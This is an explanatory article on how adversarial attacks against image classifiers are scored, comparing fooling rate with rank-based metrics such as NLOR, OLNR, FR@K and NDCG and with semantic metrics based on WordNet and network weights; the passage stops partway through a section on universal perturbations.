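# Semantic and similarity-based metrics for judging adversarial attacks on image classifiers

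## What the fooling rate measures and what it leaves out

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "terrier", "truck" or "mixing bowl". An adversarial example is an image altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier mislabels it. Methods for producing such images are called adversarial attacks, and researchers usually compare them by fooling rate, the share of tested images whose predicted label changes. A change from one breed of terrier to another raises the fooling rate as much as a change from terrier to truck. Several groups have therefore proposed scores that also depend on the similarity between the old and new labels, or between the original and altered images.

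### Rankings and small changes

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number, or logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_m$ into positive numbers that sum to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

People read $p_i$ as the probability that the image belongs to class $i$. The class with the highest value is the predicted label (the "top-1" prediction), and the values together rank all the classes. For a photograph of a Norfolk terrier, the ranking might begin with Norfolk terrier at 0.62 and Norwich terrier at 0.21, with trucks hundreds of places further down. An attacker only has to raise the second-ranked class above the first to change the label.

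*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes adversarial examples as the product of "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations". A perturbation is whatever the attacker adds to the pixels. Without a limit on its size, the attacker could cover a dog with a picture of a truck, so researchers set a maximum, ε, and measure size in one of three ways. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) explains that L0 counts the altered pixels, L2 is the straight-line distance between the two images as lists of numbers, and L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, so an L∞ limit of 10 lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to 10. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) uses an ε of at most 16 in most of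 its experiments, because people see such changes as faint noise, if they notice them at all.

### The attacks that recur

The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. In training, a network adjusts its weights to reduce a loss $J$, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the true class $y$. FGSM leaves the weights alone and changes the image $x$ instead, moving every pixel value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

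$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

FGSM changes the image in a single step, which is fast but crude. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports a top-1 error of about 63% to 69% under FGSM for ε between 2 and 32 on ImageNet, the standard test collection for image classifiers. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of the same kind and brings the image back within the ε limit whenever a step exceeds it.

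DeepFool searches for the smallest change that alters the label. It approximates the boundaries between classes as flat surfaces, steps towards the nearest one, and repeats until the label changes. The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) also seeks a small perturbation δ, by minimising $\|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x+\delta)$, where $\|\delta\|_p$ is the perturbation's size, $c$ is a constant, and $f$ is zero or below exactly when the classifier outputs the attacker's target label. Neither DeepFool nor CW uses a fixed ε, which complicates comparison with FGSM and PGD.

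A universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools a network on most images. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) computes one by going through a sample of images, adding up DeepFool-style steps and trimming the total to the size limit. At an L∞ limit of 10, one pattern per network changed the predicted label of 78.9% of unseen images for GoogLeNet, 84.0% for ResNet-152 and 93.3% for CaffeNet. A later variant, GD-UAP, finds such a pattern without using any images.

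Most of these attacks are untargeted, meaning that any new label counts as a success. A targeted attack aims at one particular wrong label, chosen by the attacker. Carlini and Wagner tried a random wrong class, the easiest wrong class and the hardest. Kurakin and colleagues chose the "least-likely class", the one that the network ranks last for the image, which can be the target of either a one-step or an iterative attack. They had noticed that untargeted attacks on ImageNet tend to produce "uninteresting misclassifications", such as one breed of sled dog labelled as another, whereas a least-likely target produces errors such as a dog labelled as an airplane. Attack designers had therefore seen the problem by 2016, but they responded by changing the attack and continued to score the results by accuracy.

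### Three ways to count success

Take $N$ images. For image $i$, let $\mathrm{pre}_i$ and $\mathrm{post}_i$ be the labels the classifier predicts before and after the attack, $y_i$ the true label and $t_i$ the attacker's target. The expression $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Then the fooling rate (FR), the targeted success rate (TSR) and the robust accuracy (RA) are

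$$\mathrm{FR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\mathrm{pre}_i \neq \mathrm{post}_i], \qquad \mathrm{TSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\mathrm{post}_i = t_i], \qquad \mathrm{RA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\mathrm{post}_i = y_i]$$

Filus and Cruz-Duarte (2025), in *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models*, report the fooling rate and the targeted success rate (TSR) side by side. Their printed formula for TSR has "≠" where their description calls for "=". A targeted attack can miss its target and still change the label, so the fooling rate is at least as high as the TSR, provided no image started with the target label.

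Robust accuracy depends on the true label, unlike the fooling rate. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) calls the ideas behind the fooling rate and robust accuracy "prediction change" and "corrupted instance", respectively, and they differ on images that the classifier got wrong before the attack. Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 images correctly. An attack changes the label on 60 of those 80 and on 10 of the other 20, and 3 of those 10 happen to get the correct label. The fooling rate is 70%. Robust accuracy is 23%, since 20 images kept their correct labels and 3 gained them. Among the 80 images that the classifier first labeled correctly, the attack succeeded on 60, or 75%.

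Published work uses all of these conventions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues counted label changes over all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, while *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) divides by the number of images the classifier first labelled correctly. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports three numbers: accuracy without an attack, attack success on the initially correct images, and accuracy over the whole set after attacking only the initially correct images. In the example above, this last figure would be 20%, because the initially misclassified images are not attacked and so cannot become correct by accident. If the test set holds only images that the classifier labels correctly, the choice of convention doesn't matter, because the fooling rate equals one minus robust accuracy. A severity score also depends on whether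 distance is measured from the pre-attack label or the true label, since the two differ on images that were misclassified before the attack.

All three counts also stop being informative once an attack always works. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a network with no special training against attacks classified 0 of 10,000 images correctly under 20-step PGD, both at one perturbation limit and at twice that limit. Robust accuracy is zero at both limits, though the errors may have been quite different.

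### One bowl, many labels

Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020), in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, illustrate what the fooling rate leaves out with a photograph that GoogLeNet correctly labels as a mixing bowl. They ran seven attacks on it. DeepFool changed the label to eggnog, and the other attacks produced labels including thimble, wool and viaduct. Pictures of eggnog nearly always contain a bowl-like vessel, and a thimble is shaped roughly like one. Wool and viaducts look nothing like a mixing bowl. The fooling rate formula counts each of these outcomes equally, as 1.

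One picture cannot establish how common such a spread is, but universal perturbations provide similar evidence on a much larger scale. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tracked how GoogLeNet's labels changed and found that the network assigned a few "dominant labels" to images from many different classes. The fooling rate would still have been 78.9% if each image had moved to its nearest neighbouring class instead.

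Eggnog looks much like a mixing bowl, but one is a drink and the other is kitchenware. Whether a better score should count DeepFool's damage to the bowl image as small therefore depends on how it measures similarity. Mopuri and colleagues went on to propose one metric based on word meaning and another based on the network's weights.

### ImageNet's classes and WordNet

Most of this research uses the version of ImageNet from a yearly recognition contest, with 1,000 classes, about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images. The organisers chose the classes so that none contains another, but did not choose them to be equally broad (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). In 2012 they replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to test whether classifiers could make fine distinctions, bringing the total to 120 breeds. (The textbook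 *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) counts 118 and Mopuri and colleagues count 117; all three counts are about 12% of the list.) Only three classes are types of people, namely groom, baseball player and scuba diver.

The fooling rate depends partly on the label list. A photograph of a dog has more than a hundred closely related wrong labels, while a photograph of a scuba diver has hardly any. If the 120 dog breeds were merged into a single class "dog", an attack that changed one breed to another would no longer count as a success, even with the same network and the same altered pixels.

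In the contest's first years, the organisers also computed a "hierarchical error", which treated confusing two dog breeds as less harmful than confusing a dog with a container ship. They dropped it because it ranked the entries in the same order as the simpler measures did. Other elaborate metrics may prove equally redundant, but this result concerned only the ordinary mistakes of competing classifiers, and an attack can cause kinds of errors that classifiers seldom make otherwise.

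The hierarchy behind that error came from WordNet, a lexical database of English. WordNet groups synonyms into sets called synsets, so "car" and "automobile" share one. It arranges the synsets from general to specific, with "chair" under "furniture" and all nouns under a single root, "entity". Each ImageNet class corresponds to a synset, so every class already has a place in the same tree.

### Wu-Palmer similarity

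To get a number out of that tree, researchers most often use a formula from machine translation. Wu and Palmer, in *Verb Semantics and Lexical Selection* (1994), wanted a computer to choose the right Chinese verb for English verbs such as "break", and needed to know how close two concepts are. They find the lowest ancestor that the concepts share and compute

$$\mathrm{sim}(C_1, C_2) = \frac{2 N_3}{N_1 + N_2 + 2 N_3}$$

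where $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the lengths of the paths from the two concepts up to the shared ancestor and $N_3$ is the length of the path from that ancestor to the root, all counted in nodes. Since a concept's depth is its distance to the shared ancestor plus the ancestor's own depth, the same quantity is twice the ancestor's depth divided by the sum of the two concepts' depths. *Semantic Similarity in a Taxonomy* (2011) gives it in this second form, which is easier to use by hand.

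Here is a small invented tree, with the root at depth 1:

```
entity (1)
├── animal (2)
│   └── dog (3)
│       ├── terrier (4)
│       │   ├── Norfolk terrier (5)
│       │   └── Norwich terrier (5)
│       └── hound (4)
│           └── beagle (5)
└── artefact (2)
    └── vehicle (3)
        ├── truck (4)
        └── bus (4)
```

| Pair | Lowest shared ancestor | Similarity, root at depth 1 | Similarity, root at depth 0 |
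|---|---|---|---|
| Norfolk terrier, Norwich terrier | terrier | 8/10 = 0.80 | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| Norfolk terrier, beagle | dog | 6/10 = 0.60 | 4/8 = 0.50 |
| Norfolk terrier, truck | entity | 2/9 = 0.22 | 0/7 = 0 |
| truck, bus | vehicle | 6/8 = 0.75 | 4/6 = 0.67 |

The ordering is sensible, but the values depend on how depth is counted. For instance, *Dense Embeddings Preserving the Semantic Relationships in WordNet* (2020) measures depth as distance from the root, which puts the root at 0 and lowers every score in the table. The last row is more troubling. Truck and bus are siblings, like the two terriers, but score lower because they sit higher in the tree. With the root at depth 1, two siblings at depth $d$ always score $1 - 1/d$, so a branch gets higher similarities simply because lexicographers have divided it more finely.

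### Cosine similarity

Other similarity sources represent each class as a vector, a list of numbers, and compare two vectors by the angle between them:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Cosine similarity is the sum of the products of two vectors' matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For example, it is 24/25, or 0.96, for (3, 4) and (4, 3), and 0 for (3, 4) and (−4, 3). Doubling a vector doesn't change the result, because only direction matters.

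Mopuri and colleagues apply the formula to class weight vectors, the final-layer weights that a network uses to score each class, so they measure how close the classes are in the network under attack. Filus and Cruz-Duarte apply the same formula to embeddings, the vectors that a language model produces for the class names, so they measure how close the classes are in a model of text.

### Two distances

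Wu-Palmer similarity and cosine similarity between classes measure how far the label moved, but not how much the image changed, and neither change determines the other. A classifier may label a dog as an airplane after an invisible change to the image, or still label it a dog after an obvious one. In experiments by Kurakin and colleagues, the one-step attack drove accuracy almost to zero as ε rose towards 128, but by then it had distorted the images so much that people could not recognise them either. A score based on labels alone would ignore this distortion and count the attack's results as severe errors.

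The ε limit is meant to rule out such cases, but does so only roughly. Carlini and Wagner used L0, L2 and L∞ because earlier work had used them. They wrote that no distance metric matches human perception perfectly, and left the search for a better one to future work.

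## Scoring an attack by how far it reorders the model's predictions

A classifier ranks every class for every image, so researchers can grade a label change by how far down that ranking the new label was before the attack. This requires no outside source of similarity. Ganeshan, Vivek B.S. and Babu (2019) proposed two scores of this kind in *FDA*, along with a new attack, the Feature Disruptive Attack (FDA).

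New Label's Old Rank (NLOR) is the place that the post-attack label held before the attack. Old Label's New Rank (OLNR) is the place to which the pre-attack label falls. If $r_i(c)$ and $r'_i(c)$ are the ranks of class $c$ on image $i$ before and after the attack, and $M$ is the set of misclassified images, then

$$\mathrm{NLOR} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} r_i(\mathrm{post}_i), \qquad \mathrm{OLNR} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} r'_i(\mathrm{pre}_i)$$

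Here is an invented ranking of six classes for a photograph of a Norfolk terrier, with three possible outcomes:

| Rank | Before | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Norfolk terrier | Norwich terrier | mixing bowl | Norwich terrier |
| 2 | Norwich terrier | Norfolk terrier | Norfolk terrier | beagle |
| 3 | beagle | beagle | Norwich terrier | bus |
| 4 | bus | bus | beagle | truck |
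| 5 | truck | truck | bus | mixing bowl |
| 6 | mixing bowl | mixing bowl | truck | Norfolk terrier |
| **NLOR, OLNR** | | **2, 2** | **6, 2** | **2, 6** |

The fooling rate counts each of the three attacks as one success. Attack A only swaps the top two labels. Attack B puts the least likely label first and the correct breed second. Attack C puts a closely related breed first but moves the correct one to the bottom of the ranking.

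### Results on ResNet-152

Ganeshan and colleagues compared FDA with three versions of PGD. PGD-ML raises the loss on the label that the network considers most likely. PGD-CW uses the Carlini-Wagner loss, which depends on the gap between the predicted class and its closest rival. PGD-LL aims at the least likely label. FDA works on the inner layers instead. At each layer it treats activations (the numbers that the layer passes on) as support for the current prediction if they exceed the local average, and it alters the image to shrink those and enlarge the rest. With a perturbation limit of 4 and five steps, the results on the network ResNet-152 were:

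| Attack | Fooling rate | NLOR | OLNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-ML | 99.5% | 21 | 247 |
| PGD-CW | 99.6% | 5 | 22 |
| PGD-LL | 88% | 594 | 90 |
| FDA | 98% | 413 | 380 |

PGD-ML and PGD-CW have nearly the same fooling rate, but PGD-ML pushes the old label about eleven times further down the ranking. PGD-LL does the opposite, bringing in labels the model had ranked low while leaving the old label fairly high. FDA scores well on both measures. It had the highest old label new rank (OLNR) on all five ordinarily trained networks in the study, though PGD-LL had a higher new label old rank (NLOR) on three of them.

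FDA's average NLOR of 413 is a little below the 501 expected if the new label were drawn at random from ranks 2 to 1,000. PGD-LL always targets the lowest-ranked label, so its average of 594, rather than 1,000, means that the attack often ended on some other label. A few extreme images can also dominate the average. If 98% of images moved to the second-ranked label and 2% to a label at rank 950, the average NLOR would be 21, the same as for PGD-ML.

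Leaving out the images on which an attack failed to fool the network can change which attack looks stronger. On a network trained on adversarial examples, with a limit of 8, FDA had an OLNR of 82 and PGD-ML had 78. FDA fooled the network on 80% of the images and PGD-ML on 85%. Counting each remaining image as rank 1 gives averages of about 65.6 for FDA and 66.1 for PGD-ML, which puts PGD-ML slightly ahead.

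Damage to captions offers one check on whether the ranks predict harm beyond the label. Ganeshan and colleagues also fed altered images to a captioning model built on Inception-V3. Its CIDEr score, which measures agreement with human captions, fell from 103 to 48 under PGD-ML, 47 under PGD-LL and 5 under FDA, while pure noise scored 3. On Inception-V3 itself, under a smaller perturbation limit, PGD-ML had an NLOR of 62 and an OLNR of 525, PGD-LL had 599 and 92, and FDA had 550 and 669. PGD-ML and PGD-LL harmed the captions about equally despite their opposite profiles, which neither rank alone would have predicted. FDA, which was high on both ranks, did far more harm.

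### A larger budget changes the order

*Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2022) tested the same kinds of attack on ResNet-50 with 20 steps and a perturbation limit of 16. The ordinary loss reached an OLNR of 712, higher than FDA's 609. The CW loss reached 350, compared with 22 in the earlier study. The two studies used different networks, so their figures are not strictly comparable, but FDA's lead in 2019 was probably due in part to the tight attack budget.

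Zhang and colleagues also proposed a loss that subtracts the average loss over all classes from the ordinary loss, so that each step pushes the true class down and every other class up by the same amount. This drove the true label to an average rank of 1000.00 out of 1,000, where the rank separates attacks no better than the fooling rate does. The new labels had an NLOR of 571, not much above the random value, so the method does not choose especially remote replacements, although they describe it as maximising "semantic distance" from the true class.

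The rank was more useful when the altered images were tested on networks other than the one attacked. On DenseNet-121, the ordinary loss and the new loss had similar success rates, 75.4% and 75.8%, but the average rank of the true label was 34 with the ordinary loss and 72 with the new one.

### Fooling rate at rank K

Mopuri and colleagues turned the old label's rank back into a rate. Their fooling rate at rank K (FR@K) is the share of images whose pre-attack label drops out of the top K:

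$$\mathrm{FR@}K = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[r'_i(\mathrm{pre}_i) > K]$$

FR@1 is the ordinary fooling rate. FR@K grew out of the "generalized fooling rate" in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018), which applies any accuracy measure to the network's outputs before and after the attack. Researchers still report success at several values of K. *GSBA^K* (2025), for example, uses a stricter test, in which an untargeted attack succeeds only if it replaces all of the original top K labels. The attack's success rate falls as K grows.

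Plotting FR@K against K gives a falling curve, and the area under it condenses the curve into one number. This is closely related to OLNR. With 1,000 classes, the average new rank of the old label over all images, fooled or not, is exactly

$$1 + \sum_{K=1}^{999} \mathrm{FR@}K$$

The full curve therefore holds the same information as OLNR without discarding the failures. Mopuri and colleagues stopped at K = 100, however, so an old label at rank 101 counts the same as one at rank 1,000. They ran seven attacks on 10,000 images that the networks had classified correctly, and obtained these areas:

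| Network | FGSM | Iterative FGSM, least likely label | PGD | DeepFool | CW | Universal perturbation | GD-UAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| VGG-19 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.29 |

PGD has the largest area on every network. Mopuri and colleagues conclude from the table that more advanced networks resist demotion better. The results for FGSM and GD-UAP fit that conclusion, but PGD does more damage to GoogLeNet than to the older CaffeNet, and universal perturbations do the most damage to VGG-19.

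### Why DeepFool and CW score so low

DeepFool never pushed the old label below rank 3 on any of the 10,000 images, and in almost every case it simply swapped the top two labels. This follows from how it works. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, estimate the distance from the image to the boundary with each other class $k$ as

$$\frac{|f_k - f_{\mathrm{old}}|}{\|w_k - w_{\mathrm{old}}\|}$$

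where the numerator is the gap between the two classes' scores and the denominator is the rate at which a change to the image can close it. DeepFool moves towards the class with the smallest distance, and that is usually the runner-up. It need not be. If the runner-up is 2 points behind and the gap closes at a rate of 1, its boundary is 2 units away. A third-ranked class that is 3 points behind, with a gap that closes at a rate of 2, is only 1.5 units away.

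At the end, the algorithm enlarges the perturbation by only 2% to make sure the image has crossed the boundary. Just beyond it, the old and new labels have almost equal scores, so the old label normally comes second. It can come third if the image lands near a point where three classes meet.

DeepFool's low area therefore reflects how little it changes the image. On GoogLeNet, its perturbations averaged 0.19% of the image's L2 norm, compared with 4.7% for FGSM at the lowest ε that fooled 90% of images. Ranking the two attacks by demotion alone ignores this difference in perturbation size.

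Mopuri and colleagues qualify the CW result of 0.02, which describes one setting of the attack. They chose a version meant to make the original label the least likely one, but found that it behaved like Carlini and Wagner's attack on the easiest wrong class. They also picked settings that kept its average perturbation comparable to that of the other attacks. Raising the learning rate, which controls the size of the attack's steps, made CW stronger on all their metrics, but rates above 0.1 visibly distorted the images.

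The loss function also affects how far an attack reorders the predictions. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with three classes whose scores are 1, 0.2 and −1.2. The CW loss pushes the top score down and the second up by equal amounts and leaves the third unchanged, so the attack moves towards the nearest decision boundary. The ordinary cross-entropy loss pushes the scores by −0.36, +0.29 and +0.07, which still favours the second class. Their own loss pushes them by −0.67, +0.33 and +0.33, which favours neither of the lower-scoring classes.

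### Comparing whole prediction lists

NLOR and OLNR each follow a single label. *Evaluation of Neural Networks defenses and attacks using NDCG and reciprocal rank* (Brama, Dery and Grinshpoun, 2022) compares whole ranked lists of labels, using two scores adapted from those engineers use to grade search results.

Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) rewards a search engine for putting relevant results near the top. Brama and colleagues take the relevance of each class from the network's output on the unaltered image. They keep the classes with a probability of at least 0.01, rescale their logits so that the relevances add up to 1, and give every other class a relevance of 0. If $R_j$ is the relevance of the class in place $j$ of a list, then

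$$\mathrm{DCG}_k = \sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{2^{R_j}-1}{\log_2(1+j)}, \qquad \mathrm{NDCG} = \frac{\mathrm{DCG}\ \text{of the attacked image}}{\mathrm{DCG}\ \text{of the original image}}$$

An unaltered image has an NDCG of 1, and a lower score means a stronger attack. In one example, the network gives a photograph probabilities of 0.62 for toy poodle and 0.37 for miniature poodle. Only these two classes pass the threshold, with relevances of 0.505 and 0.495. FGSM swaps their order, which gives an NDCG of 0.995. A targeted CW attack makes "snowmobile" the top label and moves miniature poodle to fourth place and toy poodle to eleventh, which gives an NDCG of 0.433 over the first twelve places.

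The other score, defense reciprocal rank (DRR), uses only the old label's new rank $r'$ and its new probability $p$:

$$\mathrm{DRR}_k = \frac{1+p}{r'+1} \ \text{ if the label is still in the top } k, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

After FGSM, toy poodle ranks second with a probability of 0.428, so its DRR is 1.428/3, or 0.476. After the CW attack, it is no longer in the top five, so its DRR is 0. DRR is in effect an inverted OLNR, cut off at rank 5 and adjusted for confidence.

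Brama and colleagues tested five attacks on the network VGG19, using about 550 pairs of original and altered images for each and including only successful attacks. The two targeted attacks lowered NDCG along the whole list, while the three untargeted ones mainly affected the first place, after which the score levelled off at around 0.7. Top-1 accuracy could not distinguish the attacks from one another because all of them had succeeded, and top-5 accuracy could hardly distinguish the weak attacks from no attack. NDCG and DRR made both distinctions. Brama and colleagues had expected targeted attacks to come out stronger, so the result shows that the scores agree with that expectation, but it is not independent evidence that the extra damage matters.

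Most of the comparisons use NDCG for the first place only, where the 0.01 threshold causes a problem. If the network gives toy poodle a probability of 0.995, no other class can reach 0.01, and every change of label scores 0. A change to miniature poodle would then score the same as a change to snowmobile, which is the fault the metric was supposed to fix.

### Does a high rank mean a similar meaning?

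NLOR and NDCG both treat the network's ranking for the original image as a scale of similarity. Brama and colleagues state the assumption that a well-trained model also captures "the relationships between different categories". OLNR, FR@K and DRR rely much less on this assumption, because they measure how much support remains for the old label, regardless of which label replaced it.

The poodle photograph is itself a counterexample. After three kinds of poodle and a cocker spaniel, the network's fifth choice was "seat belt". ImageNet has 120 dog breeds, so the other 116 ranked lower. Under NLOR, mistaking this poodle for a seat belt is a smaller error than mistaking it for any of those breeds. Brama and colleagues knew of this case and defend the ranking because it reflects the particular picture, including its pose and background. That is a good reason to use NLOR to estimate how strong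 an attack had to be, but the ranking doesn't measure how similar a seat belt is to a poodle.

Part of the problem is that photographs often show several things. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled ImageNet's validation images and found that 33.3% deserve more than one label and about 12% of the original labels are wrong. In a similar exercise, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, found that 87% of the "desktop computer" images also contained a monitor. An attack that changes "desktop computer" to "monitor" will usually have a low NLOR because both objects are in the picture, and the new label may also be correct. Beyer and colleagues also found that networks' second and third predictions were much less accurate than their first, though still far better than chance.

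The background also affects how a model ranks the classes. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) erased the main object from ImageNet photographs and filled in the gap. Six classifiers still predicted the missing object 13.3% of the time on average. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 classes closest to the true one, against roughly 3% by chance. They measured closeness from the weights of ten classifiers, so these neighbours are classes that networks treat alike. When they pasted objects onto other backgrounds, accuracy fell steadily as the background became less related to the object, and top-5 accuracy fell too. The same dog can therefore produce a different ranking on a lawn than in a car, and the same change of label can have a different NLOR. The curves had a different shape when distances came from WordNet or a text model, which suggests that closeness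 for a classifier differs from closeness in meaning.

Even the second-ranked label can be far in meaning from the first. Mopuri and colleagues found images on which DeepFool changed the prediction to the second-ranked label, but the Wu-Palmer similarity between the two labels was only 0.35 or 0.46. One of these pairs was brain coral and jackfruit, which look alike. They say that top-ranked labels are generally similar in both appearance and meaning, but give no figure. One could be calculated with the metric from *Making Better Mistakes* (2019), which averages the distance in a class tree between the true class and each of the k most likely classes.

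Ranks further down the list have little meaning. For the poodle, the top two classes had logits of 20.3 and 19.8, and the third had 14.3. The remaining logits went down to −6.0, spaced about 0.02 apart on average. NLOR counts the drop of 5.5 from second to third place as one step, the same as a drop of 0.02 near the bottom. *Visualizing Classification Structure of Large-Scale Classifiers* (2020) likewise found that ranks give a rougher picture of the similarity between classes than logits do. The difference between an NLOR of 5 and 400 is probably real, but the difference between 400 and 600 may reflect little more than the order of classes that already had low logits.

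Mopuri and colleagues' other two metrics, QI-Wup and QI-Vis, use one fixed similarity for each pair of classes, so they don't depend on a single picture.

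## Scoring label changes by word meaning and by network weights

QI-Wup and QI-Vis count successful attacks, as the fooling rate does, but a change of label qualifies only if the old and new labels are dissimilar enough. Quantized Inverse Wu-Palmer similarity (QI-Wup) measures this by the labels' places in WordNet, and Quantized Inverse Visual Similarity (QI-Vis) by the class weight vectors of the network under attack:

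$$\mathrm{QI\text{-}Wup} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[\mathrm{Wup}(\mathrm{pre}_i, \mathrm{post}_i) < T_s], \qquad \mathrm{QI\text{-}Vis} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[\mathrm{Vis}(\mathrm{pre}_i, \mathrm{post}_i) < T_v]$$

Wup is the Wu-Palmer similarity between two labels, and Vis is the cosine similarity between their weight vectors. Mopuri and colleagues set the threshold $T_s$ to 0.7 and $T_v$ to 0.1.

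They used the weights because appearance has no equivalent of WordNet, and collecting human judgements on so many varied classes would be very difficult. The weights can stand in for such judgements because of how the last layer works. It receives a list of numbers $h$ that describes the image and computes the logit of class $c$ as $W_c \cdot h$ plus a constant. The logit is high when $h$ points in the same direction as $W_c$, so $W_c$ is a kind of template for the class. Suppose that $h$ points exactly along $W_a$, that $W_b$ is as long as $W_a$, and that the constants are zero. The logit of class $b$ is then $\mathrm{Vis}(a,b)$ times the logit of class $a$, so a similarity of 0.25 gives class $b$ a quarter of class $a$'s logit.

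### What the threshold does

If an image keeps its label, the similarity is 1. That is never below the threshold, so the image scores 0. QI-Wup therefore can't exceed the fooling rate, and the gap between them is

$$\mathrm{FR} - \mathrm{QI\text{-}Wup} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[\mathrm{pre}_i \neq \mathrm{post}_i \ \text{and}\ \mathrm{Wup}(\mathrm{pre}_i, \mathrm{post}_i) \geq T_s],$$

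which is the share of images whose label changed to a similar class. The same holds for QI-Vis. With a threshold of 1, every change counts and QI-Wup equals the fooling rate.

The choice of threshold can decide which attack looks stronger. Here are two invented attacks on 100 photographs of Norfolk terriers, with similarities from the small invented tree used earlier to explain Wu-Palmer similarity:

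| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Label unchanged | 5 | 30 |
| Changed to Norwich terrier (0.80) | 40 | 20 |
| Changed to beagle (0.60) | 55 | 15 |
| Changed to truck (0.22) | 0 | 35 |
| **Fooling rate** | **95%** | **70%** |
| **QI-Wup, threshold 0.7** | **55%** | **50%** |
| **QI-Wup, threshold 0.5** | **0%** | **35%** |
| **Average of 1 − Wup** | **0.30** | **0.37** |

Attack A leads at a threshold of 0.7 and attack B at 0.5. The last row uses no threshold because it averages the dissimilarity over all the images. This average equals the area under the curve of QI-Wup plotted against thresholds from 0 to 1.

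Mopuri and colleagues suggest choosing $T_s$ to suit the setting, since a household device and a military one can tolerate different confusions. For their own experiments, they compared all of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and found that about 95% of the Wu-Palmer similarities are below 0.7 and about 95% of the weight similarities in GoogLeNet are below 0.1. Both similarity curves bend sharply upwards near the 95% point. The weight threshold is much lower because Wu-Palmer similarities are generally high, with half of them above 0.4 even though most pairs of classes have little in common.

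The 1,000 classes form 499,500 pairs, and each metric disregards changes within roughly 25,000 of them. The average class therefore has about 50 similar classes, but the number varies widely. The 120 dog breeds form 7,140 pairs. If all of these score above 0.7, they make up about 29% of the pairs that QI-Wup disregards, and every breed has at least 119 similar classes.

At a threshold of 0.7, QI-Wup would count a random label as dissimilar to the original about 95% of the time, so it separates near misses from everything else but can hardly distinguish an attack that produces random labels from one that produces the most distant labels possible. A lower threshold would help in principle, since at 0.4 a random label would count as dissimilar only about half the time. But when Mopuri and colleagues tried a range of thresholds on VGG-19, lowering the threshold reduced every attack's score until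 the attacks were hard to tell apart. Higher thresholds showed finer differences between attacks.

### Seven attacks on four networks

The main experiment used the same 10,000 correctly classified images, four networks and seven attacks as the test of fooling rate at rank K. The two universal perturbations did the most semantic damage. Among the attacks that compute a separate perturbation for each image, iterative FGSM aimed at the least likely label had the highest QI-Wup. Plain FGSM and PGD also scored fairly high, and DeepFool and CW generally scored lowest. The QI-Vis results were similar.

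DeepFool has a high fooling rate but does the least semantic damage, while FGSM has a lower fooling rate and does more damage. The fooling rate is QI-Wup at a threshold of 1, so the order of the two attacks reverses somewhere between thresholds of 1 and 0.7. DeepFool's semantic damage and its fooling rate at rank K are both low because it stops at the nearest boundary, which usually leads to a similar class.

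Many of the changes that QI-Wup leaves out are between dog breeds. On 800 dog photographs, image-specific attacks often made GoogLeNet choose another breed, and universal perturbations sometimes did too. Mopuri and colleagues overstate the effect of such changes when they conclude that attacks such as PGD reach fooling rates above 85% by confusing fine-grained classes that make up only about 12% of the list. If the test images are spread evenly over the classes, changes between breeds can account for at most about 12 points of the fooling rate, even if every dog photograph receives the label of another breed.

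### Universal perturbations and their recurrent classes

Mopuri and colleagues attribute the high scores of universal perturbations to a few "sink" classes that receive most of the images. When they applied one universal perturbation to all 50,000 validation images, GoogLeNet's new labels covered only 17% of the classes, or about 170.

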